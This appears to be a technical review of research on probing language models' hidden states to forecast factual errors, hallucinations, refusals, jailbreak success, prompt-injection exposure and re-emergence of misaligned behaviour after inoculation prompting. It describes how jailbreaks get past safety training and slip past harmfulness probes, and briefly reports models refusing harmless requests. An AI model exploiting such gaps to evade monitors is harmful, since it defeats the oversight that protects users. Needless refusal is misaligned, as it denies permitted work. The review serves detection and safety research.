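KEEN gives one number per entity. It can estimate that 55 percent of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the difference-of-means probe from the worked example above to predict whether each answer would be correct. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three example questions with answers, followed by the question to be answered, and the model answered in free form at temperature zero. On TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.734 for Ministral 8B to 0.826 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models did not always have higher AUROCs. The probe scored 0.735 on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which was given no special reasoning prompts, and 0.804 on Llama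 3.1 8B. The direction learned from trivia also worked on other factual topics, but not on GSM8K.

The best layer was near the middle of the network for three of the models, for example layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. It was later for the other three, including layer 76 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Early layers do worse, possibly because the model has to assemble information about the subject of the question before the last token can use it. Other researchers studying factual recall have found that early layers build a representation of the subject and that attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token.

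Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the probe gave these questions strongly negative scores, below those of the questions the models attempted and got wrong. They conclude that the direction also works as a measure of confidence. The individual cases they list for Mistral 7B fit this. Its highest-scoring correct answers about birth years were for Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. The question about the writer A. A. Milne also had a high score, though the model answered 1892 instead of 1882.

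Because "I don't know" counted as an incorrect answer, the AUROC partly reflects how well the probe separates abstentions from correct answers, which is likely easier than separating wrong answers from correct ones. The more often a model abstains, the more its AUROC may overstate how well the probe anticipates mistakes.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by excluding refusals. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google, they looked for a direction whose strength just before the reply differed between questions about films, cities and songs that the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The best direction had an AUROC of 0.732. Across a large collection of web text, it was most active on sentences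 about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

Ferrando and colleagues also studied the token at the end of an entity's name. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, such as the year of a film, and unknown if the model got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction was active on names like Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another on made-up names like "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both directions distinguish known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs, and the directions that do this best are in the middle layers.

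They then used steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to test whether these directions affect the model's behavior. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and in one example it refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the experiment shows that the "unknown" direction can cause refusals but is weaker evidence of how much it contributes at its usual strength. In a separate test, altering the model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction reduced refusals sharply, which supports a larger role for that direction.

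### Hallucination risk in other tasks

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, extended prediction beyond question answering to tasks such as translation, summarization and dialogue. They ran Llama2-7B on 15 types of task from over 700 datasets. They used a probe, a small neural network, to predict from the hidden state at the last token of the query whether the response would be a hallucination. Its average accuracy was 84 percent, with 96 percent on number conversion and 77 percent on translation. When they asked the model whether it could answer accurately, it almost always answered yes.

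The labels make this forecast look more accurate than it would be in deployment. Ji and colleagues combined three automatic measures: word overlap with a reference answer, a classifier for logical consistency, and a measure of faithfulness based on generated questions. They labeled a response good if it scored well on all three and bad if it scored badly on all three. Their rules give no label to mixed cases, which are probably the hardest to forecast.

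They also tested whether a probe can recognize material from before the model's release. They asked Llama2-7B for more details about BBC headlines from 2020, which its training data probably covered, and from 2024, which it could not have covered. The probe told the two groups apart 80 percent of the time. They matched the groups for length and general meaning, but the 2024 headlines can mention names and events that were not in the news in 2020, so a program that reads only the headlines might also do well.

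### Mathematics and code

Unlike a factual answer, which is often a single name or date, a mathematical answer depends on steps that the model has yet to write. Even so, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes, trained on competition problems from MATH with majority votes as labels, reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.85 for two Qwen math models. On GSM8K, the AUROCs for the same two models were 0.72 and 0.78.

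Probes were also used to predict whether at least one of five attempts at a programming task would pass the tests. Their AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These models solved only about 15 percent of the tasks, so the probes mostly had to identify a few easy ones, and predictions based on word frequencies in the prompt were almost as good. For GPT-OSS-20B, which solved more than three quarters of the tasks, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.71.

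Lugoloobi and colleagues also compared difficulty for students with difficulty for the model. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which have difficulty scores based on secondary school students' results. The scores come from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a student with ability a solves a problem of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + exp(b − a)), and finds the values of a and b that best fit everyone's results. A linear probe on the same kind of hidden state can predict either the student-based difficulty score or the model's own success rate.

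The probes predicted the human scores better than the model's success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the human scores and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. Some of that gap comes from the labels, since the human scores summarize the work of many students, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate comes from only five rollouts. But the labels can't explain all of it, because the gap was still more than 0.2 for the Qwen models, which had 50 rollouts. The hidden state seems to represent how hard a problem looks to people more clearly than how well the model will do on it.

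GPT-OSS-20B also wrote more reasoning for problems that students found hard, including many that it could solve reliably, so the length of its reasoning predicted its failures poorly. At every effort setting, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

### More reasoning, weaker forecasts

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from 86.6 percent at the lowest setting to 92.0 percent at the highest, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The accuracy is for MATH alone, but the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest. The table shows each test set separately.

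| Test set | Problems | Solved at low, medium, high effort (%) | Linear probe's AUROC at low, medium, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6, 91.4, 92.0 | 0.848, 0.842, 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3, 77.8, 83.7 | 0.793, 0.735, 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0, 93.3, 94.4 | 0.767, 0.660, 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0, 83.3, 93.3 | 0.731, 0.600, 0.375 |

The probe did not get worse on MATH, the largest set. AIME accounts for most of the fall in the average, and without it the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The AMC problems, which are not part of the average, are better evidence of a real decline, since the AUROC fell by 0.10 on almost 3,000 problems.

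One possible reason the AMC probe does worse at high effort is that it has fewer failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 problems. At the success rates in the table, it would contain about 250 failures at low effort and about 100 at high effort. MATH, with 6,000 training problems, would still contain about 480 failures at high effort, which may be why its probe held up. If this is the reason, a low-effort AMC probe trained on only 100 failures should do as badly as the high-effort one, and more training problems should restore the high-effort probe's performance.

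Another possible explanation is that at high effort the outcome depends more on what happens during reasoning. Suppose that at low effort a model solves half of its problems 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A forecaster that knows these rates exactly has an AUROC of 0.90 on single responses. If the rates rise to 95 and 70 percent at high effort, a forecaster that knows the new rates exactly has an AUROC of only 0.72, because whether the model solves a harder problem now depends mostly on how each attempt goes. More training data or a more flexible probe would not help, but a probe that reads the reasoning as the model writes it could do better. The effect would be smaller in the table, where the AUROCs use majority votes over five responses, which removes part of this randomness.

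Lugoloobi and colleagues favor a third explanation, that the signal survives long reasoning but becomes less linear. The small neural network's partial recovery at high effort is weak evidence for this. Its advantage over the linear probe comes entirely from AIME, where GPT-OSS-20B failed only two of the 30 problems. This gives 56 pairs of one solved and one failed problem, of which the linear probe ordered 21 correctly and the neural network 48, so the gain depends entirely on where each probe ranked the two failures. On AMC, the reported scores of the two probes are identical to three decimal places at all three settings, which is unlikely for probes trained separately and may be an error. When the target was the model's success rate, the neural network did much worse than the linear probe at high effort, with a rank correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

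A comparison between versions of Qwen2.5-7B also suggests that reasoning makes forecasting harder. On MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.846 for the version specialized in mathematics and 0.838 for the chat version, but 0.739 for a version trained to reproduce the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek version's high success rate alone can't explain its probe's lower score, because GPT-OSS-20B solved about as many MATH problems and its probe scored above 0.84. However, the probe for the original Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored only 0.769.

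### Difficulty, familiarity or the answer itself

A probe could forecast correctness by detecting how hard the question is for any model, how much the model has learned about the subject, or whether the model has already found the right answer. Any of these signals would give an AUROC above 0.5, but they lead to different predictions.

If the signal is general question difficulty, another model's hidden states should predict the outcome equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, the researchers compared a probe trained on its own states with probes that predicted its correctness from another model's states. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage. But the models' correctness matched on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so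 a probe that detects whether Gemma will succeed also predicts well whether Llama will.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They kept the original training data. On these questions one model's failure always means the other's success, so a probe trained on them could learn to reverse the other model's signal. On factual questions, a model's own states then had an advantage of about 5 percent in every comparison. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it comes from retrieving stored facts. On mathematics there was no advantage at any depth.

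This suggests another reading of the AMC result, where the probe's forecast beat the students' difficulty scores. Lugoloobi and colleagues take the result as evidence of a notion of difficulty specific to the model, but the probe could equally be detecting difficulty for language models in general, which differs from difficulty for students. A probe trained on another model's hidden states with the same labels would distinguish these explanations, and the results of Ashuach and colleagues on mathematics suggest that it would predict just as well.

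Earlier experiments also found that little of the predictive signal is specific to one model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Ji and colleagues used the hidden states of Mistral-7B to predict hallucinations by Llama2-7B, and accuracy on question answering fell only from 82.6 to 81.0 percent.

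How much of a question's difficulty is visible in its text also depends on the task. *HARISSA* (2026), which studies how language models on local devices can check their own answers, trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Most medical exam questions look about equally hard, and the outcome depends on whether the model has learned the particular fact.

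If a probe detects familiarity, it should catch errors about obscure subjects and miss errors about famous ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 factual prompts. When LLaMA-3-8B gave a wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which meant that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an associated hallucination, because his name and Chicago often occur together in the training data. They called the rest of the wrong answers unassociated hallucinations.

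Detection methods separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations. These ranges include detectors other than probes on the prompt-final state, but the hidden states for associated hallucinations and correct answers also overlapped heavily.

A probe that misses errors about familiar subjects can still score well overall, because such errors are a minority. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406, or 16 percent, were associated. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.60 = 0.85. About three in ten errors on the most popular subjects were associated, so the same detector would do worse on questions about well-known people and places, which may be what users ask about most.

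Familiarity in this sense is closer to how much information the model has stored about an entity than to the entity's fame, since KEEN forecasts accuracy much better than Wikipedia page views do. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia passages about 20 entities, one entity at a time. Its accuracy on questions about them rose by an average of 0.16 and their KEEN scores by 0.18, although the probe was trained before the fine-tuning. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly moved. For 85 of these entities, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

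To find out why, Gottesman and Geva took the hidden states of the entity's name from a middle layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them just below its top layer, skipping the layers between. This restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The information was still in the model, but the later layers had stopped the model from using it. KEEN had measured the model's stored knowledge, which no longer matched its answers.

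If the signal were the answer itself, the forecast should depend on whether the information in the prompt is correct. P(IK) does to some extent. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their model's P(IK) was 18 percent, and it rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. An article can raise the estimate just by making the subject familiar, so their tests with hints, which were partial solutions to GSM8K problems, are more informative. P(IK) was higher with hints that led to the right answer than with hints that led to a wrong one, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. But the wrong hints partly misled the model, so P(IK) does not track correctness closely.

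Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give further reason to doubt that the signal is the answer, though they measured models' outputs and not their hidden states. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, they asked models whether they could answer a question and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. After fine-tuning on new facts, all seven models answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the score became worse at separating the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose by 12 points while the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519. If the models had based their judgments on the answers, the judgments would have improved too. Further training the models to judge whether they could answer restored the AUROC and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

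Fu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to MATH problems and asked it at successive points in each solution whether it could solve the problem. Its score began near the middle and moved toward a firm yes or no as the solution grew. They compared the scores with the model's own final yes or no, so the experiment shows that the judgment becomes more settled but doesn't show that it becomes more accurate.

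## Predicting refusals, jailbreak outcomes and other conduct

Pre-generation probes can predict how a model will respond to a request, as well as whether its answer will be correct. Safety researchers probe for three things that are easy to confuse: whether the request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, and whether a jailbreak will succeed. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do what its safety training should prevent.

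Researchers can label a prompt as harmful without running the model, but they need the model's response to tell whether it refused. A jailbreak succeeds when the request is harmful and the response provides what it asks for. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) counts a response that fulfills a harmful request as a success even if it includes warnings. It does not count a vague or incoherent response, so an incoherent response is neither a refusal nor a successful jailbreak. A model can also refuse a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because its wording resembles that of a harmful one.

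### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A probe that only detects harmful requests can look like a good forecaster of refusals. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and the model refuses 90 percent of the harmful ones and 4 percent of the harmless ones. A perfect detector of harmful requests would then predict refusals with an AUROC of 0.93. On the 500 harmful requests alone, the same detector gives every prompt the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. It can't identify the 50 harmful requests that the model will comply with, which matter most for safety.

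There is some evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), which introduced the safety system SafeSwitch, found that in the deeper layers, recognizing an unsafe request and deciding to refuse it correspond to nearly perpendicular directions. A hidden state could therefore shift toward refusal with almost no change in its harmfulness score. The paper concludes that the two processes are largely independent, but the angle alone is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two quantities with perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

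*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* labeled each of an agent's turns by whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. Across eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, linear probes detected planted instructions with AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. The researchers used the test data to choose the best layer, which inflates these scores somewhat, but random directions averaged only 0.46 to 0.59.

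In a further test, the researchers searched for planted instructions that Qwen3-8B obeyed. Without retraining, the probe for that model detected these instructions with an AUROC of 0.999, even though the model followed them. A high score from this probe is therefore little help in predicting whether the model will resist.

Probes for harmful requests may detect wording rather than harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why such probes do poorly on data unlike their training data. They found in controlled experiments that the probes had learned how instructions were phrased and certain trigger words, not the harmful meaning.

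### Forecasting only when the probe is confident

Ashok and May trained linear probes to predict the model's own behavior from a middle layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They call a probe's accuracy its consistency because it measures how often the probe correctly predicts what the model does, whether or not the model's answer is right.

A probe's own confidence is a poor guide to when to trust it. Among their probes on successive tokens of a question, the early ones were slightly more confident than the later ones despite being less accurate. Ashok and May therefore turned to conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples with known outcomes to decide which forecasts to make. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the probe gives to outcome c on prompt x, and let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate. The standard method has three steps:

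1. For each of n held-out prompts, compute the score s = 1 − p(y | x), where y is what the model actually did.
2. Let q be the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
3. For a new prompt, keep every outcome c for which 1 − p(c | x) is at most q.

The method guarantees that

P(the true outcome is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

With 99 held-out prompts and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, the method keeps every outcome with a probability of at least 0.7. If no outcome reaches 0.7, the method makes no forecast.

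The guarantee assumes that the new prompt and the held-out prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when the prompts are drawn independently from the same source. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 held-out scores. The assumption fails if users start sending a different kind of request, or if attackers write prompts to get past the probe.

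In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Ashok and May state this guarantee but use a different rule in their experiments. They look for the lowest threshold t that satisfies

(held-out prompts with top probability ≥ t and a correct forecast) / (held-out prompts with top probability ≥ t) ≥ 0.9

On a new prompt, the probe forecasts the outcome it rates most likely if that outcome's probability is at least t. Otherwise, the system lets the model respond. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the system always lets the model respond.

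Suppose there are 12 held-out prompts. The probe is right on the nine where it is most confident, wrong on the next two, where its top probabilities are 0.70 and 0.65, and right on the last, at 0.60. A threshold of 0.70 gives nine correct forecasts out of ten, which just meets the 90 percent requirement. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.60 give nine out of 11 and ten out of 12, which are too low, so the rule selects 0.70. Coverage, the share of prompts on which the probe makes a forecast, is 10/12, or 83 percent. The rule selects the lowest threshold that qualifies, so it includes forecasts down to the point where the probe starts to make mistakes. The least confident forecasts are therefore usually less accurate than the 90 percent average.

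The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to this rule, because the guarantee covers all prompts, while the rule's 90 percent accuracy applies only to prompts on which the probe makes a forecast. A probe that makes a forecast on 15 percent of prompts can't be right on 90 percent of all prompts. The 90 percent is also slightly optimistic, because the threshold was chosen to reach it on the same held-out data. It can be imprecise too, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points if only 20 held-out prompts pass the threshold. Accuracy on separate test data is therefore better evidence.

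### Abstention, broken formats and low confidence

Ashok and May's main results on conduct, from the same version, are as follows.

| Behavior to forecast | Test data | Coverage | Accuracy when the probe makes a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | Over 15% | Over 90% |
| Declining to answer an unanswerable question | SelfAware | About 44% | Over 90% |
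| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | About 83% | Over 90% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Two of three question sets | Over 8% | At least 84% |
| Breaking a required JSON format | The third question set | 0% | No forecasts |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | Three question sets | Usually about 4% | High, with no single figure |

The KnownUnknown and SelfAware datasets mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The prompt's examples led the model to write out its reasoning before answering or declining, so the probe had to predict that decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Coverage differed widely between the two datasets, though the task was the same.

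Coverage was much higher for malicious requests, possibly because that task was easier. WildJailbreak contains malicious and harmless prompts, and Ashok and May told the model to refuse the malicious ones, so a probe that only recognized malicious requests would predict most of the model's decisions. To show that the probe forecasts the decision itself, one would have to test it on the malicious prompts alone.

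The format tests required the model to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON (a structured data format) with specified fields. The probes did better on bullet points than on JSON. Their minimum on JSON was 84 percent, below the 90 percent target, so the target isn't a guarantee in practice.

The low-confidence tests labeled answers either by the confidence the model stated when asked or by perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the model's own probabilities. Ashok and May labeled the quarter of answers with the highest perplexity as low-confidence and the quarter with the lowest as high-confidence, and discarded the rest. This removed the borderline cases, but the probes still usually made a forecast on only about 4 percent of the test prompts.

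These accuracies don't measure how many failures the probes catch. A probe could be right more than 90 percent of the time by making confident forecasts only on prompts where the model will follow the format, and never warn of a failure. For a warning system, the more useful numbers are the share of failures it flags and the share of normal responses it flags by mistake. The abstract of Ashok and May's revised paper, published by the NeurIPS conference, reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91 percent. That figure doesn't include how many harmless requests the system stopped.

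Raising the required accuracy has no effect until it exceeds what the probe already achieves. After that, accuracy rises while coverage falls toward zero. Forecasts were better for larger models in a comparison of Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probes could forecast which option the model would choose, with enough confidence to cover 37 percent of test prompts on average, but their forecasts of whether that option would be wrong were close to chance. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect what the model doesn't know. However, other probes do forecast errors on free-form questions, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions may partly explain the poor forecasts. Forecasting the chosen option also lets the system skip the written reasoning, which reduced computation on text classification by 65 percent on average.

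### Whether a jailbreak will succeed

Kirch and colleagues studied which jailbreaks will work, which a harmfulness probe can't determine. They combined 35 kinds of jailbreak with 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. A language model graded each response as a success or a failure. Every request was harmful, so a probe could not score well just by recognizing harmful requests.

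Most jailbreak attempts failed. The median success rate across the 35 kinds of jailbreak ranged from 2 percent on Llama-3.2-3B to 26 percent on Ministral 8B. Kirch and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the attempts were successes, which means that guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Balancing can leave little data when few attempts succeed. On Llama-3.2-3B, no kind of jailbreak succeeded more than 14 percent of the time, which together with the 2 percent median implies at most about 820 successes in total.

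Each probe took as input the hidden state at the end of the prompt, averaged over all layers. In a random split with all 35 kinds in both the training and test sets, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral 8B, and at least 70 percent accurate on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 7B. Single-layer probes were slightly more accurate at deeper layers.

The random split makes the task easier because the training data include other attempts of the same kind and, almost always, the same requests in other forms. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the kind of jailbreak and learning how often it works. Knowing the kind would help a lot on Ministral 8B, where the most successful kind worked more than 90 percent of the time and half of the kinds worked at most 26 percent of the time.

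Kirch and colleagues then tested the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They trained on nine of the ten most successful kinds and tested on the tenth, holding out each kind in turn. Average accuracy was usually under 70 percent and often below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Only a few probes were more than 80 percent accurate. Probes for Ministral 8B, which they describe as lacking safety training, were consistently more accurate on the held-out kinds.

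They conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt and that no single signal predicts success for all of them. The probes may also have mostly learned to recognize kinds of jailbreak, which would explain why they failed on new ones. Either way, a probe trained on known jailbreaks can't be relied on to forecast whether a new one will work.

Accuracy below 50 percent could mean that features that predict success for familiar jailbreaks predict failure for the new kind, but there are simpler explanations. Suppose the new kind succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the probe always predicts failure because the prompts resemble others that usually fail. If the test set keeps this success rate, the probe's accuracy is 40 percent, even if it ranks the attempts within that kind correctly. Such cases could be identified by computing AUROC separately for each held-out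 kind. Small samples could explain other cases. On Llama-3.2-3B, a balanced test set for one kind would contain at most 84 attempts, so the accuracy would have a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

Another approach is to change the label that the probe predicts. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to predict a version of semantic entropy that takes safety into account. Ordinary semantic entropy would be a poor label for jailbreaks, because a model that complies every time would score near zero. The data contained 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, so recognizing harmful requests would again help a probe score well.

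### Evidence at earlier tokens

The prompt-final state may not keep everything in the prompt in a form that a probe can use. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) studied probes that follow the design of SafeSwitch and detect harmful requests from the prompt-final state. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on harmful requests outside the training data, both plain and inside jailbreaks.

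The probes caught about 95 percent of the plain requests on all three models but missed many of the same requests inside jailbreaks. They also flagged many prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but flag more harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts that the probes flagged, along with the results of a remedy that reads the whole user message.

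| Prompts flagged (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, last token | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests in jailbreaks, last token | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, last token | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Same requests in jailbreaks, whole message | 98.1 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts, whole message | 9.5 | 15.0 | 6.0 |

Keeping more of the hidden state did not consistently help these probes detect jailbreaks. They first reduce it to 64 numbers, which could discard too much and explain the misses. When Doda increased this to 1,024 numbers, detection rose only from 72.2 to 78.0 percent on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 63.6 to 55.7 percent on OLMo3.

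Doda also measured how much of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts the probes could capture. The 64 numbers correspond to 64 directions in the hidden state. These directions contained 9 to 13 percent of the squared length of the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2.4 to 3.5 percent of that between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the share for a random direction would be about 64/4,096, or 1.6 percent. The probes therefore captured part of the difference they were trained on, but little of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

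Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the 696 jailbreaks that the probes missed across the three models. When applied to earlier tokens, the same probes flagged the tokens of the request in all 279. But a high score at an earlier token is not reliable evidence of harm. Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak and also every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the average XSTest prompt scored 0.998 at its highest token and 0.229 at the last.

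The remedy looks at how the hidden states change over the whole user message. It reduces each token's state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as the output of a process that switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. Doda's models have two such states. A message with T tokens gets the score

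score = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(sequence) − log p_harmless(sequence)]

A higher score means the sequence looks more like those in harmful prompts. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts. The method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts.

Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a finished defense. It is unclear whether the method responds to the harmful request or to the unusual text around it. Harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would help distinguish the two, but the evaluation sets include none. Doda also leaves tests that control for length to future work. Like the probes, the method detects harmful requests and does not predict the model's response, so the model may still refuse a jailbreak that the method misses.

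### Traits that a system prompt brings out

The hidden state at the last prompt token also contains information about broader traits in a model's replies. Many of these traits depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions given before the user's message. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are directions in the hidden states that correspond to character traits, and found that the state at the last prompt token can predict how strongly a prompt brings out a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) used states at the same position to forecast when a behavior that training had suppressed would return.

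The experiment concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. One way to reduce this effect is inoculation prompting, in which every training example includes a system prompt that asks for the bad behavior, and the developer removes that prompt after training. The inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned responses 1.2 percent of the time with no system prompt and 48.1 percent of the time with the system prompt from training. Other system prompts, some with quite different wording, also brought the behavior back.

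Kwon and colleagues forecast which system prompts would do this without training a probe. They first computed μ, the mean prompt-final state over the inoculated training examples. For a new system prompt t, they combined it with each question q in a set Q and compared the resulting state h(q, t) with μ:

similarity(t) = average over q in Q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The researchers then measured how often each system prompt produced the behavior across different questions, sampling 50 responses per question for misalignment. The target was therefore a rate for each system prompt, not the outcome of a single response.

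Another experiment used a harmless behavior, writing in capital letters. The training examples were written entirely in capitals in a language other than English, with a system prompt that asked for capitals. The table shows the rank correlation between each forecast and the behavior. The text baseline measures how similar the new system prompt is to the one from training, using a separate model that turns texts into vectors.

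| Behavior and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations probably arise because the text baseline relies on similar wording. The test set included system prompts that told the model not to use capitals. These prompts are worded much like the training prompt but ask for the opposite. A text-only baseline trained on the outcomes could learn this distinction, so the comparison shows only that hidden states beat a simple measure of text similarity. The hidden-state forecast also had the advantage of a choice of layer. The best layer was around the middle of the 7B model for misalignment and close to the output for capital letters, which fits the idea that capitalization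 is a surface feature.

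## How far ahead of the text the signal reaches

Forecasting that a model will refuse is much easier than forecasting the words of its refusal. In ordinary text, a hidden state contains some information about the next few tokens and very little about a token eight places ahead. But a probe at the end of the prompt can predict general properties of the whole reply. The signal takes time to appear as the model reads the prompt.

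### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model should continue with "New York City". The state at "in" has to make "New", the next token, likely. The researchers wanted to know whether they could also recover "York" from that state.

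The researchers used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Linear models that predicted the token after next from a layer-14 state were right about 25 percent of the time. A second method, which was right more than 48 percent of the time, copied the state into a separate run of GPT-J, at the end of a ten-token prompt they had optimized to bring out what the state contained. A bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another, was right 20.1 percent of the time. Predictions of later tokens were best from the middle layers, while predictions of the next token were best from the last layer.

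The 48 percent probably overstates what the hidden state contains. In the copying method, GPT-J also received the real tokens in between, so it already had "New" as input when it predicted "York". The linear models received only the hidden state, so their 25 percent is a cleaner measure. All the test tokens also came from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was more predictable than average. The copying method's accuracy rose from 26 percent when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent to 95 percent when it was above 90 percent.

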